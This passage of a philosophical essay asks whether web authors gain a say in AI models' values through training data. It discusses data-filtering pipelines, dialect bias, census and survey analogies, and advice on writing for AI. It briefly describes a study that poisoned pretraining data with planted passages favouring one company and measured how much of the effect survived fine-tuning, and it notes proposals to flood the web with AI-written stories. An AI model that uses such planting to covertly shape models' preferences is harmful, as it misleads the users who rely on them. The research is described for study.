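It may seem unfair to expect web authors to name a decision, because public debate often influences laws without being addressed to legislators. If a columnist wrote against cages for twenty years without mentioning a bill, and parliament then banned cages, most people would agree that she had some say in the ban.

But debate in a democracy tends to reach the people who decide. The columnist persuades some of her readers, and they vote. Legislators can lose their seats if they ignore enough of those readers, so they have a reason to find out what people think about hens. Her columns don't need to be addressed to parliament, because elections connect her readers' views to what parliament does.

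This connection took a long time to build. *The Enlightened Absolutists* draws on Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account of how England came to limit its monarchs. Before 1688, the Crown often manipulated or broke the terms of its loans. Afterwards, major changes to taxes or loans needed Parliament's approval, and a credible threat of removal gave the monarch a reason to respect the bargain. Complaints about the king's debts presumably had more effect once Parliament could act on them.

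A subject who petitions an absolute monarch and gets a fair hearing has had a say, even though she can't remove him. The threat of removal matters more for people who haven't addressed anyone in power, because their views need some other way to influence the decision.

AI companies face no such elections. Lawfare points out that AI constitutions, unlike legal ones, don't come from a democratic process that signals people's consent, and that no independent body settles disputes about what they mean. Users who dislike a model's values can switch to another company's model, and Carlsmith thinks that publishing constitutions helps them choose. Switching gives companies a reason to care what customers want, but it is what Hirschman called "exit" rather than "voice".

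Public debate could still reach AI companies much as it reaches parliament. The columnist's readers might press Anthropic to change Claude's constitution, or vote for legislators who promise to regulate what AI models do. If Claude became more concerned about hens as a result, the columnist would have had much the same say in its values as she had in the ban on cages. She wouldn't have had that say if the change had come only from a crawler copying her columns.

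## Do developers consider what web authors wrote?

The essayist who wrote OpenAI an open letter about animal suffering has addressed a decision, but she has a say in it only if the people making it give her letter fair consideration (uptake). Most web authors haven't written to anyone at an AI company, so a company could consider their views only while turning their text into training data, unless the model somehow considers them instead.

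### Uptake, agreement and effect

In *The Ideal of Uptake in Democratic Deliberation*, Mary Scudder calls for uptake, or consideration, of citizens' stories and perspectives as well as their arguments. She thinks deliberation gets much of its democratic force from uptake, rather than from inclusion or influence. Giving a tenants' group a seat at every housing committee meeting does little to make the committee democratic if the other members answer their email whenever a tenant speaks.

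Scudder illustrates uptake without agreement with the white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017. The marchers were protesting against the city's decision, made after months of public deliberation, to remove a statue of Robert E. Lee. Residents had heard a great deal of the marchers' message in the weeks before the rally. Scudder thinks the residents were entitled to shout the marchers down because they had already considered and rejected that message and didn't owe it another hearing. But she also thinks nobody can tell which views deserve rejection without considering them first. When a view loses, people may have legitimately rejected it or illegitimately ignored it, and the result alone doesn't show which. An input can also change a decision without any uptake, as the letter about the car park did.

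Uptake is hard to observe. Scudder (2022), in *Measuring Democratic Listening*, points out that listening happens inside people, so researchers usually look for responses instead. That method can't distinguish someone who listened and said nothing from someone who didn't listen. An AI company that never replies to an author may therefore still have considered her view. But some developers publish what they do with the text that goes into training, which is better evidence than their silence.

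Scudder, Ercan and McCallum (2023), in *Institutional listening in deliberative democracy*, distinguish public spaces, where people form and exchange opinions, from "empowered spaces", where officials make formal decisions. A healthy democracy needs ideas to pass from one to the other. Scudder and her coauthors think other theorists have focused too much on voice and too little on whether institutions listen, as if opinions only had to reach officials and be added up. They compare Australia's royal commission on child sexual abuse in institutions with the US Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. They argue that listening can be an institution's purpose or incidental to its other work, and that either way it can make minority groups more visible and credible and help them hold the institution to account.

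More expression doesn't lead to more listening. In *Democracy needs more than just voice*, Ercan, Hendriks and Dryzek compare contemporary democracy to a crowded restaurant where everyone talks louder to be heard, until nobody can hear anything. Similarly, AI developers can collect everything web authors wrote without considering what any of them said.

### One blog post's route into a model

Leading companies don't publish their full data pipelines, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents nearly everything that went into a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Suppose the blogger who thinks it cruel to keep hens in cages had published her post by 2024.

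The team started with 104 Common Crawl collections from mid-2013 to late 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. Many were copies of the same page from different years. The table shows how many documents were left after each step.

| Step | Documents left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 252.6 billion | |
| Rules on address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.7 billion | 85% |
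| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | 23% |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 1% (and 14% of the text) |
| Selecting by quality and topic | 3.15 billion | 67% |

About one document in 80 contributed to the pretraining mix. A given post had a better chance than that because duplicates made up much of what the team removed.

Most of the rules are crude. Those on length alone removed 40% of the collection, and those on symbols removed another 22%. The team also discarded pages with fewer than five sentences, so they would have discarded the blogger's argument if she had made it in four, however good it was.

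Next, the Olmo team removed copies. If a thousand people had posted the same open letter word for word, the team would have kept only one copy, whereas officials would count all thousand signatures on a petition. The team also removed most near-copies, so adding a different greeting to each letter wouldn't have helped much.

A program called a classifier then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, such as "Politics" and "Food and Dining". A post about hens might fit either of those. On a test sample, the classifier picked the right topic about 76% of the time. Another classifier scored each page for quality. The team had trained it to distinguish good examples, mostly explanatory answers and conversations with chatbots, from ordinary web text. Both classifiers are fast, simple programs that use words and short phrases and can't follow an argument. A patient explanation of how battery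 cages work would probably score higher than an angry paragraph expressing the same opinion.

To decide how much of each topic to use, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and tested how well they predicted the answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The best mixture contained far more science and software than the web does. Within each topic, the team dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of the text and repeated the best of it up to seven times. If *x* is a page's rank for quality, from 0 to 1, the average number of copies is

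*f*(*x*) = *C*(*x* − 0.4)^*p* · e^(*λ*(*x* − 0.4)) for *x* ≥ 0.4, and 0 below that

The team chose *C*, *p* and *λ* so that each topic supplied the right amount of text and no tier of pages exceeded the limit of seven. If *p* is 1, *λ* is 0 and a topic has to supply exactly as much text as it contains, *C* is about 5.6. In that case, pages in the top twentieth appear 3.2 times on average, and only one in seven of those just above the cut-off appears at all. Voters would have a strong complaint if an election counted well-written ballots three times and discarded most of the others.

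Pretraining was followed by a shorter stage, midtraining, on 100 billion tokens. More than half of this was synthetic text, including question-and-answer cards made from Reddit posts, and less than a quarter came from the best of Common Crawl. The team chose the midtraining data by testing whether each dataset improved the model's skills. Post-training then used example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. By then, the blogger's post could affect the model only through any changes it had already made to the parameters.

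The Olmo report doesn't describe anyone weighing an author's views on their merits at any of these steps. People helped judge one group of documents, the academic PDFs, but they did so to decide which kinds contained private information that the team should leave out. Everywhere else, people set the rules, ran the programs and compared test scores. The leading companies may treat the text they collect differently, but they collect even more of it, so their staff probably don't read much of it.

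Published views can affect a model without anyone weighing them. Ceron and colleagues found that 3.8% of the documents they sampled from Olmo 3's pretraining text leaned left and 2.2% leaned right. In the example conversations for post-training, the figures were 2.3% and 0.4%, so the ratio of left to right rose from less than two to one to about six to one. The Olmo team describes choosing its post-training data to teach skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Unless the team had another aim it doesn't mention, the rise in that ratio was a by-product of those choices.

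Other developers discard text on a similar scale. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German pipeline that reduced 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion. Developers may come to discard less, because *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that with a large enough model and enough training, an unfiltered collection gave better results than the filtered ones. If developers stopped filtering for quality, many more authors would have an influence, but they wouldn't have any more uptake, because developers can keep a post without considering what it says.

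### Whose writing do the filters keep?

A filter can favour some authors over others even if nobody weighs their views. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, an early collection of web text whose makers had removed every page containing a word from a blocklist. They found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammar.

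Most newer filters are classifiers. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 of them on web pages that an automated tool had labelled as African American Language or as the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language. African American Language made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the 12 main collections they examined.

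The labels are unreliable. When three native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of African American Language in fewer than a third of the pages that the tool had rated most likely to contain it. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If the pages in the filter test were similar, some of the filters may have been removing lists that no developer would want. But the mislabeling also means that the collections probably contain even less African American Language than the percentages suggest.

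The checkers also judged that 51% of the pages in filtered C4 with features of African American Language were probably not written by native speakers. Most of those pages didn't seem to be written by humans, and some of the rest came from companies imitating the dialect on social media, so a model could learn the dialect partly from adverts.

The bias may continue in post-training, where developers often use a reward model to score answers so that training can favour the better ones. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were, on average, about 4% less accurate on texts resembling African American Language.

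The newest evidence is about the people a text mentions rather than the person who wrote it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on sentences from a 2024 web crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. A list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people, so the pattern depends on the filter. Some of the sentences were presumably pornography, which developers have good reason to leave out.

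Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one and what harm might come of keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, although the researchers had picked many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them. The students wanted to keep 54 sentences because removing them would lose a political viewpoint, and 16 because they were first-person testimony. This is closer to uptake than anything in the Olmo pipeline, because somebody read what an author had written and asked what would be lost without it. But the students were auditing the filters for a study, not for a developer.

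### Is the model listening?

A defender of Branwen could say that the model is the reader that matters, rather than anyone at the company, and that it does more with the blogger's argument about hens than most politicians do with a letter. The model takes in the argument, can repeat it to anyone who asks, and may act on it when a farmer wants help designing a henhouse.

Uptake has to come from whoever makes the decision, though, and a model in pretraining doesn't decide what its values will be or which text it learns from. A finished model may have a small part in such decisions, since several Claude models commented on drafts of Anthropic's constitution. If one of them had repeated the blogger's argument and the people writing the constitution had thought it over, those people would have given it some uptake, while the model would only have passed it on.

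A finished model does make decisions of a kind, such as what to tell the farmer. Imagine a judge who, as a child, heard her grandmother complain about landlords every Sunday. The judge may be a little harder on landlords as a result, and may even remember one of her grandmother's arguments and think it a good one. The grandmother helped to form the judge, but it would still be odd to claim she had a say in what the judge's values should be.

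It's also doubtful that learning to predict a text counts as considering it. The penalty in pretraining depends only on the probability the model gave the author's words, so it can be the same for a sound argument and for nonsense. When an egg producer replies on its website that cages protect hens from pecking one another, training makes the model better at predicting that claim too. Training doesn't compare the two claims to see which has better support. Somebody who considered both might change her mind about cages, whereas a model can keep getting better at predicting both.

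Models do learn to follow arguments, perhaps because this helps them predict how a text will continue. If someone pastes the blogger's post into a chat and asks whether she is right, a good model can set out her reasons, check them against what else it knows and point out a mistake, which looks a lot more like consideration. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes using this ability to summarise and group thousands of people's contributions, work that now takes teams of trained facilitators. It warns that minority views are often underrepresented both in training text and in the summaries that models write. In a scheme like this, though, the model reads contributions in order to report them to people, whereas pretraining doesn't report the blogger's view to anyone.

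A model can also write convincingly as the blogger, which may give the impression that it has understood her. Scudder's theory gives a reason not to rely on that impression. Sodoma and Sharp explain in *Beyond Dichotomies* that Scudder contrasts listening with a recent emphasis on empathy, understood as imagining oneself in another person's position. For example, an actor can play a striking miner convincingly without considering whether the strike is justified.

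Researchers don't fully understand what happens inside a model as it learns, and Scudder's point that listening is internal applies here too. Something like weighing reasons might happen there, but it would serve to predict the next token, and the developer would still decide which values to reinforce.

### Choosing text for its effect on values

Some developers select text for what it says. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model analyses the meaning of documents to find "policy-prohibited data". Tice and colleagues removed writing about AI to see whether the model would behave better without it. A developer who selects text to improve a model's values is responding to what people wrote, which might seem to be what uptake requires.

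A developer who removes warnings about deceptive AI from training data because they might make a model deceptive has considered their effect but not whether they are true. Similarly, a boarding school might take a novel about running away out of its library because pupils who read it keep running away. The school has responded to the novel's content, and in a sense taken it seriously, but it hasn't considered whether the novelist is right that boarding schools are miserable.

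One way to tell whether developers considered what someone wrote is to ask whether better reasons could have changed their decision. A planning committee that is considering objections is more likely to accept a stronger one. But a filter that removes everything about the dangers of AI will remove a warning however careful and convincing it is. A more convincing warning may even be a worse influence on a model trained on it, if it describes the danger more vividly.

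Developers can still select text because they have considered the writers' views. If people at a company read several bloggers on caged hens, argued about the posts, decided the bloggers were right and doubled the weight of such posts, they would have considered the bloggers' view and acted on it. They could also have considered the view and left the weights unchanged, since considering it only requires that someone involved in the decision think about the reasons for it.

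That person wouldn't have to read every post. By Scudder's reasoning about Charlottesville, a company that has given white nationalism a fair hearing and rejected it can filter out white nationalist pages without studying each new one. This defends many filters against the charge of ignoring people. It doesn't cover a rule about symbols, or a classifier that checks whether text resembles chatbot conversations, because those don't remove posts for their views, so a removal doesn't mean anyone considered the author's view and rejected it.

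People at AI companies read some of what the public publishes about their models, and OpenAI says it has changed its Model Spec in response to published critiques. If an employee read the blogger's post, found her reasons worth discussing and raised them with colleagues who write the spec, her view would get real consideration. This could happen even if a filter had already dropped the post from the training data for having only four sentences.

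## Is being in the training data like being counted in a census?

Most web text affects a model without anyone considering what its author thinks. A census similarly affects a government without anyone considering the opinions of the people counted. The Census Bureau's *2030 Census* explains that the US count determines how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. The figures also inform decisions about hundreds of billions of dollars in federal funding for things such as hospitals and roads. More than 300 federal programmes use them, including the one that pays for school lunches, according to Education Week's *Changes to Census Could Affect School Funding, Programs* (2026). Everyone counted has the same effect on the figures, whether they are a three-year-old or a senator.

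### Counting people who can't vote

In *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016), the US Supreme Court considered what being counted in the census does for people who can't vote. Texas had drawn its State Senate districts to have roughly equal numbers of residents. The usual measure of inequality between districts adds the percentages by which the largest is above the average and the smallest is below it. For the Texas map, this came to 8.04% by total population but more than 40% by eligible voters. Sue Evenwel and Edward Pfenninger lived in districts with unusually many voters and argued that the map made their votes worth less than other people's.

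Their complaint is easier to see in a hypothetical state with two districts of 100,000 residents, each electing one senator. The first has 80,000 voters and the second has 40,000, because more of its residents are children or non-citizens. The districts are equal in population, but their voter counts differ by 40,000, which is 67% of the average of 60,000. Each vote in the second district weighs twice as much, because half as many voters share a senator. (The gap is smaller on the measure that Kolodny takes from Goldman. A vote would break a tie about one time in 250 in the second district and one in 350 in the first.) The second district's votes weigh more because its 60,000 non-voters are counted, but those residents still have no vote.

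The Court ruled unanimously that Texas could keep its map. Justice Ginsburg reasoned in her opinion that representatives serve all residents, including those who can't vote. Children have a stake in good schools, for instance, and a non-citizen may need help with a benefits office. If districts have equal populations, the same number of people can bring "requests and suggestions" to each representative. The Court did not decide whether a state may equalise the number of voters instead.

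So the count gives non-voters a fair share of a representative's attention. If one of them writes to her senator and he considers her letter, her say comes from the letter rather than the count. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, also titled *Evenwel v. Abbott*, points out that she has no established right to equal access to him, or even to a reply. Web authors get less, because nobody at an AI company has the job of dealing with requests from the people whose text is in the training data.

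A commentary from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organisation, objects that counting non-voters only gives more power to the voters who live near them. Nothing requires those voters to use that power in their neighbours' interests.

Both sides appeal to the debates in Congress over the Fourteenth Amendment in 1866. Representative James Blaine argued for counting everybody, because "women, children, and other non-voting classes" might have as vital an interest in the laws as voters did. Others worried about the Southern states, which were keeping freed slaves from voting while demanding extra seats on their account. Congress decided to keep counting everybody, but added a penalty for states that denied men the vote.

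The two arguments are compatible, because whether non-voters gain from being counted depends on who votes on their behalf. The 60,000 non-voters in the second district will probably benefit if they are mostly the voters' own children, but being counted makes their position worse if the voters despise them.

Slavery was the starkest case of this. Under the original Constitution, officials counted each enslaved person as three-fifths of a person when dividing up House seats. James Madison recommended the ratio, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *The Impact of the Three-fifths Clause on Representation* (2021). The Southern states wanted to count enslaved people in full because that would have given their free populations more weight in the House. Under the three-fifths ratio, a state with 300,000 free people and 200,000 enslaved people counted as having 420,000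 people, so its free population had as much weight as 420,000 free people in a state without slavery. A full count would have raised that to 500,000.

*A Compact for the Good of America?*, from the African American Intellectual History Society, cites research showing that the three-fifths clause changed the result of over 55% of roll-call votes in the Congress of 1799 to 1801. The clause also gave Virginia five extra electoral votes, which supplied Thomas Jefferson's margin of victory in 1800. Enslaved people therefore had a large effect on who governed the country, but their enslavers got the benefit, and counting enslaved people more fully made things worse for them.

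No web author's position is remotely like that, but web authors can, in a much milder way, strengthen people they oppose by contributing to a total. The novelists who object to AI training have presumably made models better at writing fiction, which helps the companies they object to.

In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed leaving non-citizens without a green card out of the census figures used to divide House seats among the states. The census has never excluded residents because of their immigration status, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). In the proposed rule, the administration argues that unauthorised immigrants, among others, aren't "members of the body politic", Roll Call (2026) reports. On that view, being counted is also a sign of membership, which may be why people care about the census even when it makes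 little difference to them.

The proposal attracted 150,000 public comments. The Census Bureau's notice (2026) set a deadline for comments "to ensure consideration during the decision-making process". A non-citizen who sent one in was trying to influence a particular decision, and she knew whom she was addressing. If officials considered her comment, she had a say in whether the census should count her, which she wouldn't get just from being counted.

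### "No vote, no census"

British women made the same distinction in 1911, when they couldn't vote in parliamentary elections. The Women's Freedom League called on women to boycott that year's census, and Emmeline Pankhurst's Women's Social and Political Union joined in. Their slogan was "No vote, no census".

The National Archives describes what suffragettes did on census night, 2 April. Princess Sophia Duleep Singh, a maharajah's daughter, wrote on her form that "as women do not count, they refuse to be counted". Other women stayed away from home so there would be nothing to record. About 500 women and 70 men spent the night at a skating rink in central London, and ten women camped on Putney Heath in three caravans while the police watched. After Eleanora Maund's husband filled in their form, she crossed out her own name. He then added a note in red saying that his wife was unfortunately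 a suffragette and that the entry must stand.

The census counted women just as it counted men. The boycotters objected to being counted by a government that wouldn't let them vote, not to the census itself. Annie Kenney, one of the leaders, told the Daily Mail that if a suffrage bill passed, the women who had refused to take part would send in their full details.

Some committed suffragists disagreed with the boycott and chose to give the government accurate data for its health and welfare reforms. The historian Jill Liddington examines their reasons in *Vanishing for the vote*. Purvis (2014), reviewing the book, explains that Liddington sees the dispute as one between "government by the people" and "government for the people". Liberal ministers such as David Lloyd George wanted the second, and a woman who cared about poor families had a good reason to help these ministers. Lloyd George's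 National Insurance Bill, an early foundation of the British welfare state, became law later that year.

Women didn't get the vote that year. Probably 3,000 to 4,000 people took part in the boycott, and the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, was unmoved. The minister in charge of the census had quietly agreed with the home secretary that a police estimate of the number of boycotters in each building would be enough, so the government still counted many of them, though only roughly. It didn't fine any of the women, although each had risked a £5 penalty.

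Duleep Singh's census form shows that the channel matters little. Her neighbours used the same form to report how many people lived in their houses, but she used hers to tell the government that women should have the vote, knowing that officials would collect it. She met the conditions of intention, awareness and directedness even though nobody had designed the form for that purpose. It's less clear whether any minister considered what she wrote.

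### The four conditions side by side

The table applies the four conditions to an ordinary census return and an ordinary piece of web text. The last three rows cover other differences between them.

| | Census return | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Usually missing, since people mostly answer because they have to | Usually missing, since authors are writing for other people |
| Awareness | Strong among the adults who fill in the form | Varies from none to a general idea of how training works |
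| Directedness | Weak, because the form goes to officials but doesn't address any decision | Missing, except in the few texts that address AI developers or their decisions |
| Uptake | Missing, because the form gives no view to consider | Missing in the data pipelines, though staff read a few texts |
| Weight | One for each person, apart from errors | Anything from nothing to millions of words |
| Use | Mostly fixed by law in advance | Up to the developer |
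| Content | A headcount and some facts | Opinions, reasons and stories as well as facts |

An ordinary census return doesn't give anyone a say, though it meets the awareness condition better than web text does. Some people meet more of the conditions than the table suggests. A mother might fill in the form carefully because she wants her town to get another school and knows that officials will use the figures to decide. She meets the intention condition, and perhaps the directedness condition too. But her neighbour, who thinks the town already has too many schools, adds just as much to the case for a new one by being counted. A headcount can't be positively sensitive to what people think, because it is the same whatever they think.

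Unlike the census, web text records people's opinions. If the neighbours argued about the school online, their posts would express both views, and a model trained on enough posts like theirs might come to lean one way or the other. Ceron and colleagues' results suggest that this happens with political opinions. But neither neighbour can be sure that a developer will keep her post, give it the same weight as the other one, or use it for a purpose she could have predicted, whereas the census gives people all three assurances.

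Comparing web authorship to a census therefore makes it sound better than it is in one way and worse in another. A resident whom the census misses can complain that officials made a mistake, because they are supposed to count everyone once. Education Week reports that the 2020 census missed about 5% of Hispanic people and 3% of children under five. Nobody could work out a similar figure for training data, because there's no right number of words for each person to have in it.

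### A census, a sample or neither?

A census tries to reach everybody, while a sample survey reaches a small number of people chosen at random so that they resemble everyone else. If web text were a good sample of what people think, it would matter less that most people hadn't written any of it.

Sidney Verba, a political scientist and a great believer in sampling, argues in *The Citizen as Respondent* (1996) that a government can't give equal consideration to everyone's needs and preferences unless it knows about them equally well. It learns about them largely from people who take part in activities such as voting, writing letters and joining campaigns. Apart from voting, these activities attract people with more money, education and practice at dealing with organisations. In the study behind *Voice and Equality*, which Verba co-wrote, about 90% of people with advanced education and a professional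 job said they planned meetings and gave presentations, compared with about 5% of people with a high school education and a lower-status job.

Verba compares people receiving Social Security pensions with those receiving AFDC, then a benefit for poor families with children. The AFDC recipients were more than twice as likely to have had serious trouble paying for basic needs such as food and housing, yet the pensioners were three times as likely to have taken some political action about their own programme. A politician who relied on letters would have heard most from the group that was managing better.

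A survey avoids this because the researchers pick the respondents and keep calling until they answer. People don't need money, confidence, or much interest in politics to take part. Verba says surveys therefore give citizens something close to equal representation, although some people are hard to find and, by the 1990s, 25–30% of those contacted for the leading academic surveys were refusing.

Writing online is much more like sending letters to politicians than like answering a survey. People choose whether to do it, and it takes time, an internet connection and some confidence with words. The amount people write also varies far more than the number of letters they might send. Imagine a village of 1,000 people where ten have each published a million words, 90 have each written 10,000 words of comments, and the rest have written nothing. The ten have produced 92% of the village's text. Suppose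 80% of the villagers and 80% of the commenters want a wind farm, but seven of the ten prolific writers oppose it. If everyone wrote only about the wind farm, about 66% of the text would oppose it.

A random sample of the text wouldn't help, because it would give every page, rather than every person, the same chance of selection. Developers don't sample randomly anyway, since their quality filters favour some kinds of writing. Much web text also doesn't come from individuals. A census doesn't count companies, but a training set may include their product pages and press releases, along with text that other models wrote.

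Unequal influence can be fair. Verba found that the Americans most strongly opposed to abortion devoted 58% of their political activity to the subject, compared with 11% for those most strongly in favour of abortion rights. He thinks it reasonable for politicians to give extra attention to people who care so much. By the same reasoning, a blogger who writes about hens every week might deserve more influence on that subject than someone who never thinks about them. But Verba distinguishes people who are silent because they don't mind from those who are silent because they lack the means to speak, and a developer can't tell the two groups apart because neither has written anything to examine. The length of someone's writing is also a poor measure of how much they care, since a copywriter may write a million words about mattresses without feeling strongly about them.

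Verba doesn't think surveys are a practical remedy for political inequality. The people who pay for a survey choose the questions, so respondents can't raise problems the pollsters haven't thought of. The answers are often crude, and some respondents have no opinion until the interviewer asks for one. Surveys are also expensive, so wealthy interests are better able to commission them. He concludes that surveys "can hardly change things" and that greater equality of income and education would do more, though he has no plan for achieving it.

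Web text doesn't have some of these faults. People writing online choose their own subjects and can explain themselves at any length. Someone surveyed about whether the government should ban cages for hens probably wouldn't get to say that she used to work on an egg farm and describe what she saw there, but she could do so in a blog post. However, Verba's objections to participation apply fully to web text, and web text lacks participation's main advantage, which is that people are trying to tell the government something.

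When American academics campaigned to save their research funding, Verba reports, a congressional staffer remarked, "Those ladies and gentlemen in the social sciences sure know how to write letters." The academics were not a representative sample of taxpayers, but they had a say because they wrote to Congress about a decision it was making. Nearly all the text in a training set, by contrast, was written for someone other than the AI or its developers.

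Even a perfectly representative sample wouldn't give everyone a say. If a developer trained a model only on text from a representative group of 10,000 people, its values might match the public's much better than current models' values do, but everyone outside the group would have contributed nothing. Lovett and Zuehl reject lottocracy, in which citizens drawn by lot make the laws, for the same reason.

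### What it's worth to be reflected

There is still value in a model reflecting what people wrote. The blogger who writes about caged hens may care much more about the hens than about being consulted. If models come to share her view and advise farmers accordingly, she has correspondence, meaning that the outcome matches what she wants. She might well prefer that to having a developer consider her argument carefully and reject it.

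People also have practical reasons to want to be in the data. Education groups warned the Census Bureau that when it misses people, school districts may underestimate how many places they need. Similarly, a model may misunderstand someone whose dialect hardly appears in its training data, or answer her badly. More text in her dialect would probably help, whether or not the people who wrote it had any say in the model's values.

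Lovett and Zuehl's algorithm for perfectly just laws is the extreme case of getting good results without a say. Its citizens affect the laws only as people affect decisions through a census, because their circumstances are part of the input. Lovett and Zuehl think the citizens would lose something, but they also see weighty reasons to give up a say in exchange for just laws in a society as unjust as ours. If an AI's values were good enough, a similar exchange might be worth making.

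A model that learns from web text is a poor stand-in for the algorithm, though. The algorithm produces just laws because a reliable deity designed it to, whereas a model learns from whatever people happened to write, which can differ a good deal from what they want. A father who swears at referees on a football forum probably doesn't want a chatbot to talk that way to his children.

People also want different things, and a model's answers about cages can't fully satisfy both the blogger and the egg producer. After an election, the losers can see that officials counted their votes by the same rules as everyone else's. If the egg producer loses out in training, he can't know whether it was because his side wrote less, a filter dropped its pages, or the developer agreed with the blogger.

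Opinions also change. Lovett and Zuehl compare their algorithm to a constitution that living people can't amend, which many democrats dislike even when its contents are good. Training data is somewhat similar, because so much of it is old. Someone who opposed same-sex marriage in 2005 and has since changed her mind can vote differently at the next election, but her old posts may still be on the web, where a crawler can copy them for the next model. Citizens would never need to correct the algorithm's laws, since those are perfect by definition. People who live with AI models have no such guarantee, so they have more use for a say.

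## Do people who write for AI, or withhold their text, gain a say?

Most people who write on the web aren't thinking about AI, but a few publish in the hope that models will learn from their text. These few meet the conditions of intention and awareness, so if web authorship gives anyone a say in AI values, it should give them one.

### How to write for a model

Gwern Branwen's *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* advises people who write for AI to make their text easy to copy by avoiding login walls, slow pages and sites that ban AI crawlers. They should also leave out long quotations, because a developer's software might delete the essay as a duplicate. Branwen considers news and politics a waste of time because the web already has too much of both. He recommends recording what nobody has written down yet, including the writer's own values, especially surprising ones. His ideal text would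 be in an African language that hardly exists online and describe how a farmer built a fence, what broke, and how the village gossips ended up helping him.

Branwen also thinks the order of a text matters. If an author quotes a wrong answer and then corrects it, a model in training has to predict the mistake before it reaches the correction, so the author should first say that the answer is wrong. By this reasoning, the researcher who described an AI copying itself and then objected should have started with her objection. Branwen calls all this speculation, and he acknowledges that ordinary people may soon have nothing left to teach a model.

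Some people ask on forums where to post so that as many companies as possible will collect their writing. Cowen suggests being nice to the models, according to The American Scholar. Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software engineering, writes in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans* that this works no better than being nice to Google. He wants models to pass his ideas on to other engineers, but he thinks trying to shape the models' personalities is pointless because, if it can be done at all, AI companies will take control of it.

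Much of this advice is about getting text past the filters and affecting the model's parameters, and has little to do with persuading anyone at an AI company. An author could follow all of it and affect a model without any developer considering her view.

Suppose a man wants more oaks in his local park. He scatters acorns where he knows the parks department seldom mows, and twenty years later the park has oaks. He meant this to happen and knew how it would. He did some of the planting himself, but he had no say in the department's planting plan because he never told the department what he wanted. People who write for models are in much the same position, and a few of them may influence models as they intend.

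### Scott Alexander's objections

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that people who write for AI will gain a say in its values. In *Writing For The AIs*, he imagines writing a good argument for atheism and asks whether it would make future AIs more likely to be atheists. He expects developers' training to determine a model's views on religion instead. He thinks companies will train models to be neutral because religion is too sensitive to leave to the web. Even if they didn't, he thinks their other training would affect a model's religious opinions, as training for helpfulness seems to push models towards Buddhism.

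*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Graf's team trained small models on web text in which a very small share of passages had been planted to favour one company over a rival, for pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The models came to favour the same company. The team then fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations unrelated to the planted passages. About 40% of the effect survived in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one eleven times larger. If the trend continues, very little would survive in a leading model, though a preference between aircraft makers may not behave like a moral value.

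But Alexander chose a subject that any company would worry about. An essay might have more effect if it covered a subject that developers haven't addressed, such as the design of henhouses.

Alexander then supposes that developers' training doesn't decide the matter. If the AI averages all the religious opinions in its data, his essay would barely change the average, because that data includes thousands of years of writing. If the AI thinks the question through, a superintelligent one will go far beyond anything the essay could add. He asks what theory of AI motivation would let a good essay carry weight alongside millions of Reddit comments and still matter to an AI much smarter than its author.

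In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested two models on subjects that mainstream news hardly covers. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten of the relevant answers. The models found these sites by searching the web, so the result doesn't show what happens in training. But it suggests that a few pages can matter a great deal where there is little else to read, which fits Branwen's advice to write what nobody else has.

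A superintelligence might be able to work out every argument for atheism, but it couldn't work out by thought alone that the people of a certain valley would rather keep their old church than have cheaper electricity. Someone has to tell it, which gives people a reason to write but also makes the essay something like a survey answer. Alexander's imagined atheist wanted to convince the AI that there is no God, but the AI would learn only that one more person in the 2020s thought so.

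For his last objection, Alexander imagines an AI that lets all humans, living and dead, vote on some moral questions. One might be how far to accept the repugnant conclusion, the view that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a small, very happy one. He doubts there are enough such questions for a whole career of writing to convey a writer's votes better than "a short list of moral opinions" would.

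A list only covers the questions its author thought of. The essays of the blogger who writes about caged hens would be a better guide to what she would think of octopus farming than a line reading "against cages". But Alexander is right about the ballot, because an election needs countable answers. Nobody is holding this election, though, so if she posted her list on her blog today, it would just be more web text.

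Alexander also tells of a man with good connections at major AI companies who planned to train AIs on hundreds of great works of literature and ethics. Alexander argued for half an hour that this was a bad idea. The man said he would do it anyway, but invited him to recommend books, and Alexander couldn't think of one. If the man was listening, Alexander had a say in the project by arguing against it, even though he lost the argument and recommended no books.

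### Five thousand novels

One author's small share of the training data matters less if thousands of people, or one person with a language model, can add more text. Aaron Silverbook proposed this in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*. He guessed that training sets held about a billion words of fiction about AI, 70% of it about AI misbehaving. Doubling the other 300 million words would take 3,000 books of 100,000 words each, which a model could write for about $7,000. He wrote that "any alignment strategy which hinges on the internet being nice is already doomed", but thought the idea was worth trying.

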